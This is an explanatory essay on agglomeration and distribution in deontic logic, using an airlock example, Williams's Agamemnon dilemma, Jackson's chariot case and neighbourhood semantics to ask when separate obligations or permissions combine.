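# Agglomeration in deontic logic: when permissions and obligations for separate acts extend to doing them together

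## Obligation, permission and the combining of acts

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Two of its questions are whether someone who may do each of two things may do both, and whether someone who must do each of two things must do both.

An airlock is a small chamber between a spacecraft's cabin and the vacuum outside, with an inner door and an outer door. The crew may open the inner door, and they may open the outer door, but they may not have both open at once, because the cabin would lose its air. They also have a duty to keep a warning lamp lit and a duty to keep at least one door shut. The two permissions do not combine into a permission to have both doors open, but it would be odd to deny that the two duties combine into a duty to do both.

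Agglomeration, which many papers call aggregation, is the inference that if two acts are each obligatory, or each permitted, then doing both is too. Distribution is the converse inference, from the status of doing both acts to the same status for each.

Agglomeration and distribution are not peculiar to deontic logic, since any predicate of acts may have or lack either property. "Alice can afford", an example from the post *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’*, distributes but does not agglomerate. If Alice has enough money for both a Prius and a Camry, she has enough for either one, but she may have enough for each without having enough for both. "Takes Alice more than an hour" agglomerates but does not distribute. If cooking and ironing each take her more than an hour, doing both does too, even if she overlaps them, but two forty-minute jobs can together take more than an hour. "Alice did" has both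 properties, and "takes Alice exactly an hour" has neither. The meaning of "and" therefore doesn't settle how "must" and "may" behave. The post defends agglomeration for "ought" but grants that a sceptic may reasonably demand a positive argument for it.

"Both" also needs a precise meaning. In the weak sense that the post gives to "A and B", an agent who ran on Wednesday and thought on Thursday has by Friday done the act of running and thinking. The parts can come in any order and far apart in time. In that sense, an astronaut who leaves through the airlock opens both doors, which is allowed, because the rule is against having them open at the same moment. In the airlock example, A therefore means "the inner door is open" and B means "the outer door is open", at the same moment.

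### Acceptable worlds

O(A) reads "A is obligatory" and P(A) reads "A is permitted". The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not", so the rule of the airlock is O(¬(A ∧ B)). The usual practice takes O as basic and defines permission from it:

P(A) = ¬O(¬A)

An act A is forbidden when it is obligatory not to do it, written O(¬A), and permitted otherwise. Versions of this scheme go back at least to William of Ockham in the Middle Ages, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006).

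To fix when such formulas are true, logicians use possible worlds. A world is a complete way things could go, and an acceptable world is one that breaks no norm in force. O(A) is true when A holds in all acceptable worlds. P(A) is true when A holds in at least one. The semantics also requires that there be at least one acceptable world, which means that it is possible to comply with all the norms together. In the full version each world has its own set of acceptable worlds, so that norms can vary from world to world, but the airlock needs only one set:

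| World | Inner door (A) | Outer door (B) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | shut | yes |
| 2 | shut | open | yes |
| 3 | shut | shut | yes |
| 4 | open | open | no |

World 1 makes P(A) true and world 2 makes P(B) true. A and B hold together only in world 4, which is not acceptable, so A ∧ B is forbidden. Every acceptable world has at least one shut door, so O(¬A ∨ ¬B) is true. But O(¬A) is false because of world 1, and O(¬B) is false because of world 2. The crew must keep at least one door shut, but they have no duty about either door in particular. Adding the lamp doubles the number of worlds to eight, of which three are acceptable, namely worlds 1 to 3 with the lamp lit.

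Since P(A) is defined as ¬O(¬A), one would expect O(A) to be equivalent to ¬P(¬A). By the definition, however, ¬P(¬A) gives O(¬¬A), and getting from there to O(A) requires replacement of equivalents, the rule that logically equivalent descriptions of an act have the same deontic status. The worlds semantics validates this step because A and ¬¬A hold in exactly the same worlds.

### Standard deontic logic

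Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the benchmark system that other deontic logics revise. It adds three principles for O to ordinary propositional logic. The arrow → means "if ... then", and ⊢ marks a formula as a theorem.

- K: O(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B)). If it is obligatory that B holds if A does, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory.
- No conflicts: O(A) → ¬O(¬A). If an act is obligatory, its omission is not. Given the definition of P, this amounts to "whatever is obligatory is permitted".
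- Necessitation: if ⊢ A, then ⊢ O(A). Every logical truth is obligatory.

Necessitation looks strange, since nobody has a duty to see to it that it either rains or doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family of modal logics, and adds that few people have made a point of defending it on its merits.

Inheritance is the rule that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. That is, if ⊢ A → B, then ⊢ O(A) → O(B). Given the theorem A → B, necessitation gives O(A → B), and K then gives O(A) → O(B). Applying inheritance in both directions gives replacement of equivalents.

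Distribution for O is then a one-line affair. A ∧ B logically implies A, and it logically implies B, so by inheritance O(A ∧ B) implies O(A) and implies O(B). Agglomeration takes a little longer:

1. ⊢ A → (B → (A ∧ B)), a truth of propositional logic.
2. ⊢ O(A) → O(B → (A ∧ B)), from line 1 by inheritance.
3. ⊢ O(B → (A ∧ B)) → (O(B) → O(A ∧ B)), an instance of K.
4. ⊢ O(A) → (O(B) → O(A ∧ B)), from lines 2 and 3.

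Line 4 is agglomeration: given O(A) and O(B), we have O(A ∧ B). Both proofs go through without the no-conflicts axiom.

This result follows because O means "in all acceptable worlds". If the lamp is lit in all of them and at least one door is shut in all of them, then both are true in all of them. The converse also holds, which gives distribution. Both inferences depend only on the meaning of "all", not on anything about duty. P means "in at least one acceptable world", so permissions need not combine in the same way.

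SDL also has an equivalent set of axioms that includes agglomeration itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists them: distribution, agglomeration, replacement of equivalents, the axiom that some logical truth is obligatory, and the axiom that no contradiction is. If A implies B, then A is equivalent to A ∧ B, so replacement and distribution give inheritance, which together with agglomeration yields K. To see this, suppose O(A → B) and O(A). Agglomeration gives O((A → B) ∧ A), and since (A → B) ∧ A implies B, inheritance gives O(B). The no-conflicts axiom also follows, because O(A) and O(¬A) would agglomerate into an obligation to bring about a contradiction, which the last axiom rules out. Because agglomeration is a separate axiom here, a logician who distrusts it can drop it and keep the others.

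Logicians have found reasons to distrust inheritance as well. Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that if it is obligatory to mail a letter, then by inheritance it is obligatory to mail it or burn it, and someone who burns the letter can claim to have fulfilled that second duty. Distribution leads to the Good Samaritan paradox, which Arthur Prior published in 1958. Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If this is written as an obligation that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him, then by distribution it is obligatory that Smith has been robbed. Defenders of SDL reply to Ross that nobody who knows the letter must be mailed would bother to assert the weaker duty. They reply to Prior that Jones's duty is conditional, so that he ought to help Smith given the robbery. The reply to Prior seems stronger, since it places the fault in the translation into symbols and not in the rule. Other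 logicians accept the paradoxes as real problems and build logics without inheritance.

Agglomeration can also be derived from ordinary talk of wrongness, without SDL. *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’* starts from the claim that a person ought to do A if and only if she acts wrongly in every possible world where she does not do A. Suppose that this is so for A and also for B. Any world where she fails to do both is a world without A or a world without B, and she acts wrongly in all of those. She therefore ought to do both. The argument is valid, but it applies only to what the post calls global oughts, verdicts that already take in every morally relevant factor. A promise to return a sword creates a local ought, which no longer holds as a verdict once it turns out that the owner means to kill someone with it.

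The starting claim is equivalent to its contrapositive, that she does A in every world without wrongdoing, which is the acceptable-worlds reading of O in different words. The proofs therefore show that anyone who reads "must" as "in all acceptable worlds" is committed to agglomeration. They give no independent reason to read it that way, and someone who thinks two duties can fail to combine will reject the reading.

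### Three senses of "permitted"

SDL has only one permission operator, P, but "permission" has at least three senses in everyday speech. Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. Explicit permission is expressly granted by a norm, as when the airlock's manual contains the line "Crew may open the inner door". Open permission means that every way of performing the act is acceptable.

Permission in SDL is weak, since P(A), or ¬O(¬A), means only that there is no duty not to do A. An act that no norm addresses is therefore permitted in the weak sense but not explicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website that stored people's search data before any law dealt with the practice, when no norm forbade or explicitly permitted it. SDL cannot represent this gap, because it classes every act as obligatory, forbidden or optional, and "optional" means only that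 neither the act nor its omission is forbidden.

Open permission requires much more. Under the airlock rules, the crew have weak permission to open the inner door, and the manual may also give them explicit permission. They do not have open permission, because one way to open the inner door is to do so while the outer door is open. Logics that treat acts as transitions between states can express open permission directly. In these logics, an act has open permission when every possible execution of it ends in a state without violations.

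### From von Wright to Williams

Modern deontic logic dates from 1951, when the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published "Deontic Logic" in the journal *Mind*. The revised text, von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1956), takes permission as basic and defines an act as obligatory when its omission is not permitted. His letters stand for kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, rather than propositions, so his symbols cannot express "it is obligatory that it is obligatory to smoke". He also denied that logic alone makes a tautologous act obligatory, so his system has no rule of necessitation. Other logicians switched to propositions within a few years, and von Wright soon followed them.

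Von Wright also worked without possible worlds, but he reached the same result about O using what amounts to the airlock table. Two acts A and B yield four combinations: both, A without B, B without A, and neither. He assumed that a disjunction of acts is permitted exactly when at least one of its members is. Omitting A is the disjunction of "B without A" and "neither", so O(A), which denies permission to omit A, forbids both of those combinations. Likewise, O(B) forbids "A without B" and "neither". Together they forbid every combination except doing both, and so does O(A ∧ B). This gives his law that O(A ∧ B) is identical with O(A) ∧ O(B), which combines distribution and agglomeration.

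Von Wright listed this law among others and gave no special defence of it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams attacked one half of it, the inference from an obligation to do each of two acts to an obligation to do both. His paper "Ethical Consistency" (1965) concerns people who ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. In it, as Beirlaen (2011) recounts in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Williams proposed to give up agglomeration for "ought" altogether.

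## Whether two obligations make one joint obligation

Williams's attack concerned moral dilemmas. A person is in a moral dilemma when she ought to do each of two things and can do each, but cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds the condition that neither requirement overrides the other. Someone who has borrowed a weapon ought to give it back, but if the owner has gone mad, the duty to protect people from harm takes priority, so the case is a conflict but not a dilemma.

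Williams's main example is Agamemnon, the commander of the Greek expedition against Troy. He ought to further the expedition, and he ought to spare his daughter Iphigenia, but a goddess is holding up the fleet until he sacrifices her. According to Beirlaen, Williams traced such conflicts to the facts, not logic. A commander can normally further an expedition and spare his daughter, and Agamemnon could too if the goddess relented. Williams therefore preferred to describe the case as two separate duties that circumstances have made incompatible, rather than as "he ought to kill her and he ought not to kill her", which sounds inconsistent.

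### The argument from dilemmas

Let A be furthering the expedition and B be sparing Iphigenia, and let Can(A) mean that the agent is able to do A. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, gives the standard argument that such a case leads to a contradiction:

1. O(A), a premise.
2. O(B), a premise.
3. ¬Can(A ∧ B), a premise.
4. O(A ∧ B) → Can(A ∧ B), an instance of "ought" implies "can".
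5. (O(A) ∧ O(B)) → O(A ∧ B), agglomeration.
6. O(A ∧ B), from lines 1, 2 and 5.
7. ¬O(A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 4.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Lines 1 to 3 are only the assumption that there is a dilemma, so one must deny that dilemmas exist, reject the principle that "ought" implies "can", or reject agglomeration.

Lines 1 to 3 are consistent on their own. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus made this point in 1980. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies her definition to a defence attorney who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The two rules are consistent because there are possible worlds in which clients never commit perjury, but an attorney whose client has just lied under oath still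 faces a conflict between them.

McConnell gives two reasons for accepting agglomeration, though he grants that neither is conclusive. First, it seems natural that someone who ought to do each of several things ought to do all of them. Second, obligation resembles necessity, and if A and B are each necessary, so is A ∧ B. The comparison with necessity has the same weakness as the proofs based on acceptable worlds, because a defender of dilemmas can refuse to read "ought" that way.

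### Giving up agglomeration

Williams accepted "ought" implies "can" and rejected line 5. He started from what people in dilemmas think. Agamemnon thinks he ought to further the expedition, and he thinks he ought to spare his daughter, but he does not think he ought to do both, because he knows he cannot. Williams saw the same pattern in "can", since Agamemnon can do either without being able to do both.

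He also pointed to other words that people use to assess actions, such as "desirable", "advisable" and "prudent". Each may apply to one act and to another without applying to doing both. Similarly, a man may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both.

These examples show that evaluative words don't agglomerate in general, but "ought" could still be an exception. Williams did not claim to have conclusively disproved the principle. He points out that Agamemnon doesn't think he ought to do both, but perhaps that is only because Agamemnon assumes that "ought" implies "can". A philosopher who rejects that assumption can say that Agamemnon ought to do both and is bound to fail.

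Williams returned to the subject in 1985 and, as Fives (2024) recounts, treated agglomeration as part of "the morality system", his name for a modern way of thinking about obligation that leaves no room for real dilemmas. "Ought" implies "can" does not by itself rule out Agamemnon's predicament, because he can fulfil each duty separately. To conclude that one of his duties must lapse, philosophers also need agglomeration. Bas van Fraassen had also rejected agglomeration in 1973, and other logicians have since built formal systems without it.

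Rejecting agglomeration blocks some ordinary reasoning. Beirlaen takes an example from John Horty. The law obliges Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, written O(F ∨ S). Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight, written O(¬F). It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service. The usual proof first joins the two duties to get O((F ∨ S) ∧ ¬F). Since (F ∨ S) ∧ ¬F implies S, inheritance then gives O(S). Without agglomeration, the first step fails and we cannot conclude that Smith ought to do the service.

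In *Problems of the Self*, Williams had already denied that "do x or do y; do not do x; so do y" is an inference when a single speaker issues the commands. "Do x or do y" allows the hearer to choose x, and "do not do x" withdraws that choice, so the speaker has changed his mind. But Williams grants that an agent who hears the two commands from different authorities and wishes to obey both would be reasoning logically in recognising that he should do y. Smith is in much the same position, with one duty from the law and the other from his pacifism, so his case remains a good reason not to give up agglomeration entirely.

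Beirlaen proposes, as a compromise, that two duties agglomerate only when the agent can fulfil both. Replying to him in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, Matchett (2011) agrees that this comes closer to everyday reasoning, but one of her reasons seems mistaken. She claims that if we gave up agglomeration altogether, fulfilling one of two duties would free the agent from the other. However, O(A) and O(B) are still separate duties without agglomeration, and fulfilling A leaves O(B) in force. We lose only the joint duty and whatever depends on it, such as Smith's conclusion. Matchett also complains that even a better logic won't settle which duty Agamemnon should act on. This is true, but Williams was only trying to describe the predicament without contradiction.

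### Giving up "ought" implies "can"

E. J. Lemmon, in 1962, and Roger Trigg, in 1971, took dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought" implies "can" instead. On this view Agamemnon ought to do both things even though he cannot. McConnell explains that regret is supposed to support this view because, whichever duty Agamemnon acts on, he will regret neglecting the other, and the regret makes sense if he ought to have done that as well. But Williams can explain the regret equally well by saying that Agamemnon ought to have done each thing, so regret doesn't favor either view.

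Other objections to the principle that "ought" implies "can" do not depend on dilemmas. Beirlaen discusses two from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. The first is that "Jones ought to jump over the moon" doesn't sound odd, even though Jones can't do it. This objection is weak, since a sentence can sound natural and still be false. The second is that the principle seems to let people escape their duties by making themselves unable to fulfill them. Suppose a man promises to meet a friend at six, then boards a long flight at five. By six he can't keep the promise, so the principle implies that he no longer ought to. A defender can reply that he did wrong at five, when he made himself unable to keep it.

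Marcus kept a version of the principle as advice that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that they can do everything they ought to do. This version does not support line 4, because failing to follow the advice does not cancel a duty.

### A contradiction without agglomeration

Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, argues that dilemmas lead to further paradoxes, which rest on more secure principles than agglomeration and "ought" implies "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a derivation of this kind. It uses the no-conflicts axiom, O(A) → ¬O(¬A), together with a strong form of inheritance. The strong form extends an obligation not only to its logical consequences but to whatever must accompany it as a matter of physical fact. With □ for "it is physically necessary that", the strong form reads:

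□(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B))

The derivation starts from the same dilemma:

1. O(A), a premise.
2. O(B), a premise.
3. ¬Can(A ∧ B), a premise.
4. □(B → ¬A), from line 3.
5. O(¬A), from lines 2 and 4 by strong inheritance.
6. ¬O(¬A), from line 1 by the no-conflicts axiom.

If Agamemnon spares Iphigenia, the fleet stays in harbour. So if he ought to spare her, he ought not to further the expedition. But he also ought to further it.

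Rejecting agglomeration does not block this derivation, so Williams would also have to give up another principle, and the others are harder to give up. The no-conflicts axiom follows from the definition of permission and the claim that whatever is obligatory is permitted, and the Encyclopedia, citing Brink, says that both seem to be conceptual truths. Even Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, wrote that a deontic logic without the axiom keeps only truisms and paradoxes. Someone who denies that there are dilemmas can still use this second argument even if they treat "ought" implies "can" as a substantive moral claim or drop agglomeration.

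Defenders of dilemmas most often reply by rejecting strong inheritance. The Encyclopedia, discussing a different point, describes an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic to save his life. The pain is unavoidable, so by strong inheritance the medic ought to cause it. It seems more natural to say that she ought to amputate and that the pain is a regrettable side effect. Supporters of the rule can answer, much as defenders of SDL answer Ross, that "she ought to cause the pain" is true but misleading. The medic's case doesn't refute the rule, but makes it look less secure than the no-conflicts axiom.

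The argument is also limited to cases where two duties exclude each other. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Suppose that giving up the first child, giving up the second, and refusing are each forbidden. She cannot comply with all three prohibitions, but she can comply with any two by doing what the third forbids. By strong inheritance, the prohibition on giving up the first child yields only a duty to give up the second or refuse. The other two yield similar either-or duties, and no act turns out to be both obligatory and forbidden.

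The three prohibitions produce a contradiction only if agglomeration first joins them into a duty to take none of the options, which is impossible. This fits the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's claim, as reported in the Encyclopedia, that plausible principles may rule out conflicts between obligations but not situations in which every option is forbidden. Opponents of dilemmas can therefore argue against Agamemnon's dilemma without agglomeration, but they may still need it to argue against Sophie's.

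### A duty to do one or the other

Earl Conee (1982) and Michael Zimmerman (1996) hold that the principles in these arguments are conceptual truths and conclude that there are no dilemmas. They must then explain what Sophie ought to do. Zimmerman says she has a disjunctive duty, O(A ∨ B), to save one child or the other, but no duty to save either child in particular. The airlock crew's duty about the doors has the same form.

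Brink defends the disjunctive answer by distinguishing prima facie obligations, which hold unless something outweighs them, from all-things-considered obligations, which are final verdicts. Prima facie obligations can conflict without either outweighing the other. In such cases, Brink argues, the only all-things-considered obligation is to satisfy one or the other. Sophie therefore has no all-things-considered duty to save the first child and none to save the second, so there are no separate duties to combine. This protects agglomeration in the same way as the similar distinction between local and global oughts in *Agglomeration of 'Ought'*.

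The disjunctive answer is easy to accept in some cases. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, few would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. We also don't think that someone who can afford to support only one of several good charities is bound to fail morally. The disjunctive answer is harder to accept when every option means doing something terrible, not just leaving some good undone.

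Marcus and Williams argue that people in such situations do wrong whatever they choose. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and appropriately so. Since guilt is appropriate only if one has done wrong, she does wrong either way. McConnell replies that the situation calls for regret, which requires only the loss of something good. Anyone who insists that she should feel guilt is already assuming that she has done wrong. The Encyclopedia adds the example of a careful driver who kills a boy whose sled shoots out into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, yet most people would understand his guilt and would find it strange if he felt none. So even guilt that seems fitting is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

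McConnell also argues that not knowing which of two duties prevails doesn't show that neither does, just as an open question in history or physics may still have a correct answer. This argument works better for Sartre's student than for Sophie. The student must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, and the facts about how much he could help may settle the matter. Sophie's two duties come from the same rule and have the same weight, so the disjunctive duty is the better reply in her case. It keeps all the principles in both arguments, but it requires denying that she does wrong whatever she does.

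### A promise and an apology

The Encyclopedia observes that if dilemmas are the only reason to reject a principle, the two sides are in a standoff. A better test of agglomeration would use duties that raise no dilemma. One candidate is a puzzle that the logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named the pragmatic oddity in the 1990s. You ought to keep your promise, O(K), and if you don't keep it, you ought to apologise. You don't keep it, so you ought to apologise, O(S). Agglomeration gives O(K ∧ S), a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

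One reply is that the two duties hold at different times. Once you have broken the promise it is too late to keep it, and only the duty to apologise remains. Beirlaen's restricted rule gives the same result, since at that point you can't do both.

Neither reply covers duties that remain in force after someone violates them. Suppose one airlock rule requires at least one door to be shut, and another requires the breach alarm to sound if both doors are open. Both doors are now open. The crew still ought to have a door shut, and they ought to have the alarm sounding. By agglomeration, they ought to have a door shut while the alarm is sounding, which would be a false alarm. Beirlaen's restriction does not block this inference, because that combination is possible.

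Another reply is to treat the duty about the alarm as conditional throughout. In the best worlds where both doors are open, the alarm sounds, but in the best worlds overall, a door is shut and the alarm is silent. So there is no unconditional duty to sound the alarm that agglomeration could combine with the duty about the doors. The difficulty is that when both doors are open, the crew want to know what to do now, and sounding the alarm is surely part of it. A logician who wants to conclude that the crew then have an unconditional duty to sound the alarm has to restrict agglomeration, for example by refusing to combine a duty with another that arises only from its violation.

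### Attila and Genghis

Frank Jackson's paper *On the semantics and logic of obligation* (1985) develops an account of "ought" that makes both agglomeration and inheritance invalid. Roughly, something ought to be so if things would be better with it than without it. In Jackson's example, Attila and Genghis are driving their chariots towards each other. If neither swerves, they will collide. If exactly one swerves, they will miss each other. If both swerve, they will have a worse collision. In fact neither is going to swerve, and neither would swerve if the other did. The values in this table are only illustrative:

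| What happens | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither swerves (the actual course) | collision | −10 |
| Only Attila swerves | no collision | 0 |
| Only Genghis swerves | no collision | 0 |
| Both swerve | worse collision | −20 |

If Attila swerved, Genghis would drive straight on and the value would be 0 instead of −10, so Attila ought to swerve. By the same reasoning, Genghis ought to swerve. But they are not jointly obligated to swerve, because if both did, the value would fall from −10 to −20. They can both swerve, so this is not a dilemma, and Beirlaen's restriction doesn't help either.

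Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, define obligation similarly. For them, an act is obligatory when the closest situation in which the agent does it is better than the closest one in which she doesn't. If the closest situation in which Attila swerves leaves Genghis's course unchanged, their definition gives the same result for the numbers in the table. Their account also blocks Ross's inference. They note that giving to the Red Cross may be obligatory even when giving to the Red Cross or pinching the cat is not.

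A defender of agglomeration can say that the principle concerns one person's duties, while Attila and Genghis each have their own. If one driver steered both chariots by remote control, her duty would again be disjunctive. It would be natural to say that she ought to make exactly one of them swerve, but unnatural to say of either chariot that she ought to make that one swerve.

Defenders can also argue that the case changes the background facts when it moves from the separate acts to the joint one. "Attila ought to swerve" is true given that Genghis will drive straight on, and "Genghis ought to swerve" is true given that Attila will drive straight on, but if both swerve, neither fact holds. On the acceptable-worlds reading, exactly one chariot swerves in every acceptable world, but not always the same one, so neither driver has a duty to swerve. Jackson's supporters can answer that Genghis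 will in fact drive straight on, and that telling Attila he has no duty to swerve would be bad advice. The two sides disagree about whether an "ought" should take account of what people will actually do, including what they will do wrongly.

### Professor Procrastinate

The same disagreement affects distribution, the converse of agglomeration. In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, and he is able to do this. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be the worst outcome. It would be better for him to decline, so that someone else could write it. It seems that he ought to accept and write the review, O(A ∧ W), but perhaps it is false that he ought to accept, O(A).

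Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, explains the dispute with a similar example from Zimmerman. A man is invited to his former girlfriend's wedding. The best thing he could do is go and behave well, but if he went he would behave badly. Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists deny that he ought to accept, because of what would happen if he did. Actualists have to reject distribution, while possibilists can keep it.

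Actualists have to give up agglomeration as well. On their view, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, because that would have the best outcome, and he ought to decline, because declining would turn out better than accepting. Agglomeration would combine these into a duty to accept, write the review and decline. Yet Jackson and Pargetter insist that no ethical theory should make it impossible for people to do everything they ought to do. Their theory can meet this requirement because it bases duties on what the agent would do. If Procrastinate were going to accept and write the review, accepting would lead to the best outcome, so he would have no duty to decline.

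According to Nair, some philosophers conclude from such disputes that distribution should not be a theorem of deontic logic, even if it is true. They argue that competent moral philosophers deny it and that logic should be neutral between moral theories. The same argument would count against agglomeration, which Williams and van Fraassen denied. Nair rejects the demand for neutrality. He regards logic as a very abstract theory of reality that should be tested against moral arguments, just as ethics should be tested against logical ones.

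## Logics that block or restrict the joining of obligations

Suppose a spacecraft's medical rules require the inner door of the airlock to be open, so that the crew can reach an injured astronaut, while its fire rules require the same door to be shut. If A means "the inner door is open", the crew have the duties O(A) and O(¬A). SDL excludes such conflicts with the axiom O(A) → ¬O(¬A). Rules can conflict like this whether or not there are moral dilemmas, so a logic for rulebooks has to drop this axiom. But if we keep the rest of SDL, any such conflict absurdly makes every act obligatory.

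### Deontic explosion

Let B mean "the outer door is open", a matter that neither set of rules covers.

1. O(A), a premise.
2. O(¬A), a premise.
3. O(A ∧ ¬A), from lines 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
4. ⊢ (A ∧ ¬A) → B, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.
5. O(B), from lines 3 and 4 by inheritance.

The derivation works for any B, so the crew ought to open the outer door and also ought to keep it shut. A single conflict about one door makes everything obligatory, which logicians call deontic explosion. The derivation does not use the principle that "ought" implies "can".

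Line 3 is itself strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has promised Jones to meet him and has promised Smith not to meet Jones. He could keep either promise, but agglomeration combines the two duties into a single duty to both meet Jones and not meet him.

Logicians have tried to stop the derivation at each of its three steps. Dropping or restricting agglomeration removes line 3, and restricting inheritance removes line 5. Paraconsistent logics keep both rules but drop line 4. Their models include "impossible worlds" in which A and ¬A are both true, so a contradiction no longer implies everything.

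### Obligations as a list of propositions

If O(A) is true exactly when A holds in all acceptable worlds, agglomeration follows automatically, so a logic without agglomeration needs a different truth condition for O(A). Neighbourhood semantics provides one. It treats a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true and gives each world a list of such sets, called its neighbourhood. O(A) is true at a world when the set of worlds where A is true is in that world's neighbourhood.

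The airlock has four worlds. Only the inner door is open in world 1, only the outer door in world 2, neither in world 3 and both in world 4. So A is the set {1, 4}, B is {2, 4}, and A ∧ B is {4}. Suppose one rule requires the inner door to be open, another requires the outer door to be open, and the list contains only {1, 4} and {2, 4}. Then O(A) and O(B) are true, but O(A ∧ B) is false because {4} is not on the list.

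Replacement of equivalents holds in every such model, because equivalent statements pick out the same set. Any further principle corresponds to a condition on the list:

- Inheritance holds if, whenever a set is on the list, every larger set that includes it is there too.
- Agglomeration holds if, whenever two sets are on the list, so is their overlap.
- No contradiction is obligatory if the empty set is not on the list.

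Inheritance can therefore hold without agglomeration. Adding every larger set that contains {1, 4} or {2, 4} brings in {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, but not {4}.

The same method can model the conflict between the medical and the fire rules. The list now consists of {1, 4}, {2, 3} and every set that includes either of them. O(A) and O(¬A) are both true, but {2, 4} includes neither set, so O(B) is false and the conflict does not make everything obligatory. The propositions on this list are exactly those that hold either in every world the medical rules allow or in every world the fire rules allow, so "obligatory" means "required by at least one of the codes". Agglomeration fails here for the same reason that it fails for permission in SDL, where "permitted" means "true in at least one acceptable world". Lou Goble has studied a logic of this kind, called P, which keeps inheritance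 and gives up agglomeration.

### What the loss costs

Blocking agglomeration also blocks Smith's argument from "fight or do alternative service" and "don't fight" to a duty to do the service. Van Fraassen raised the same difficulty in 1973 with two commandments, to honour one's father or mother and not to honour one's mother, from which it seems to follow that one should honour one's father. Logicians now call this van Fraassen's puzzle.

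A neighbourhood model confirms that O(F ∨ S) and O(¬F) do not entail O(S), where F means that Smith fights and S that he serves. Let Smith only fight in world 1, only serve in world 2, do both in world 3 and do neither in world 4. Then F ∨ S is {1, 2, 3} and ¬F is {2, 4}. Let the obligatory propositions be these two sets and every set that includes either of them. S is {2, 3}, which includes neither, so O(S) is false. Smith does serve in world 2, the only world where he meets both obligations.

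Smith's two duties don't conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which a conflict exists but is irrelevant to the conclusion. The man with the incompatible promises about Jones also ought to visit Tom, O(T), and ought to hand Tom a letter from Jane if he visits him, O(T → L). Surely he ought to hand over the letter, O(L). If a logic does not allow O(T) and O(T → L) to be joined, O(L) does not follow. If it allows them to be joined but has no rule of inheritance, it yields O(T ∧ (T → L)) but still not O(L).

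Paraconsistent logics also fail here. In an impossible world where he both visits Tom and doesn't, T and T → L can be true while L is false, since T → L counts as true whenever T is false. Smith's argument fails in the same way, because F ∨ S and ¬F can both be true in an impossible world where S is not. So all three strategies, if applied without restriction, block conclusions about duties that aren't involved in any conflict.

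### Joining only compatible obligations

An obvious repair is to join obligations whenever they are logically compatible. Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, calls this principle Consistent Agglomeration: if A and B are consistent, then O(A) and O(B) imply O(A ∧ B). It restores Smith's conclusion, because he can serve without fighting, and it does not allow anyone to join A with ¬A. But it leads back to explosion if inheritance stays in place:

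1. O(A), a premise.
2. O(¬A), a premise.
3. O(A ∨ B), from line 1 by inheritance.
4. O((A ∨ B) ∧ ¬A), from lines 2 and 3 by Consistent Agglomeration.
5. O(B), from line 4 by inheritance.

Line 4 is legitimate because A ∨ B and ¬A are both true when the inner door is shut and the outer door is open. The step would fail if B were incompatible with ¬A, but then one can infer O(¬A ∨ B) from O(¬A) and join it with O(A) to get O(A ∧ B). Any B that is not a contradiction is compatible with A or with ¬A, so one of the two derivations always works. Everything possible therefore becomes obligatory, which is hardly better than everything being obligatory. Boylan credits Goble with showing in 1996 that Consistent Agglomeration is incompatible with dilemmas.

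Lines 3 to 5 have exactly the form of Smith's argument: A or B is obligatory, A is forbidden, so B is obligatory. A rule that depends only on the form of the formulas therefore cannot allow Smith's conclusion and block the explosion. The two disjunctions have different origins. The law itself requires Smith to fight or serve, but no rule requires the crew to open the inner door or the outer door. That "duty" holds only because the medical rules require the inner door to be open, which the fire rules forbid.

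The same difficulty affects Beirlaen's proposal to join two duties only when the agent can fulfil both. He left the axioms for later work and suggested that such systems might avoid the problems Goble found with other restrictions on agglomeration. The problems remain if O(A) and O(¬A) can both hold, because the crew can shut the inner door and open the outer one, so line 4 still follows. Beirlaen would answer, following Williams, that real conflicts never have this form, since only the circumstances make the two duties incompatible.

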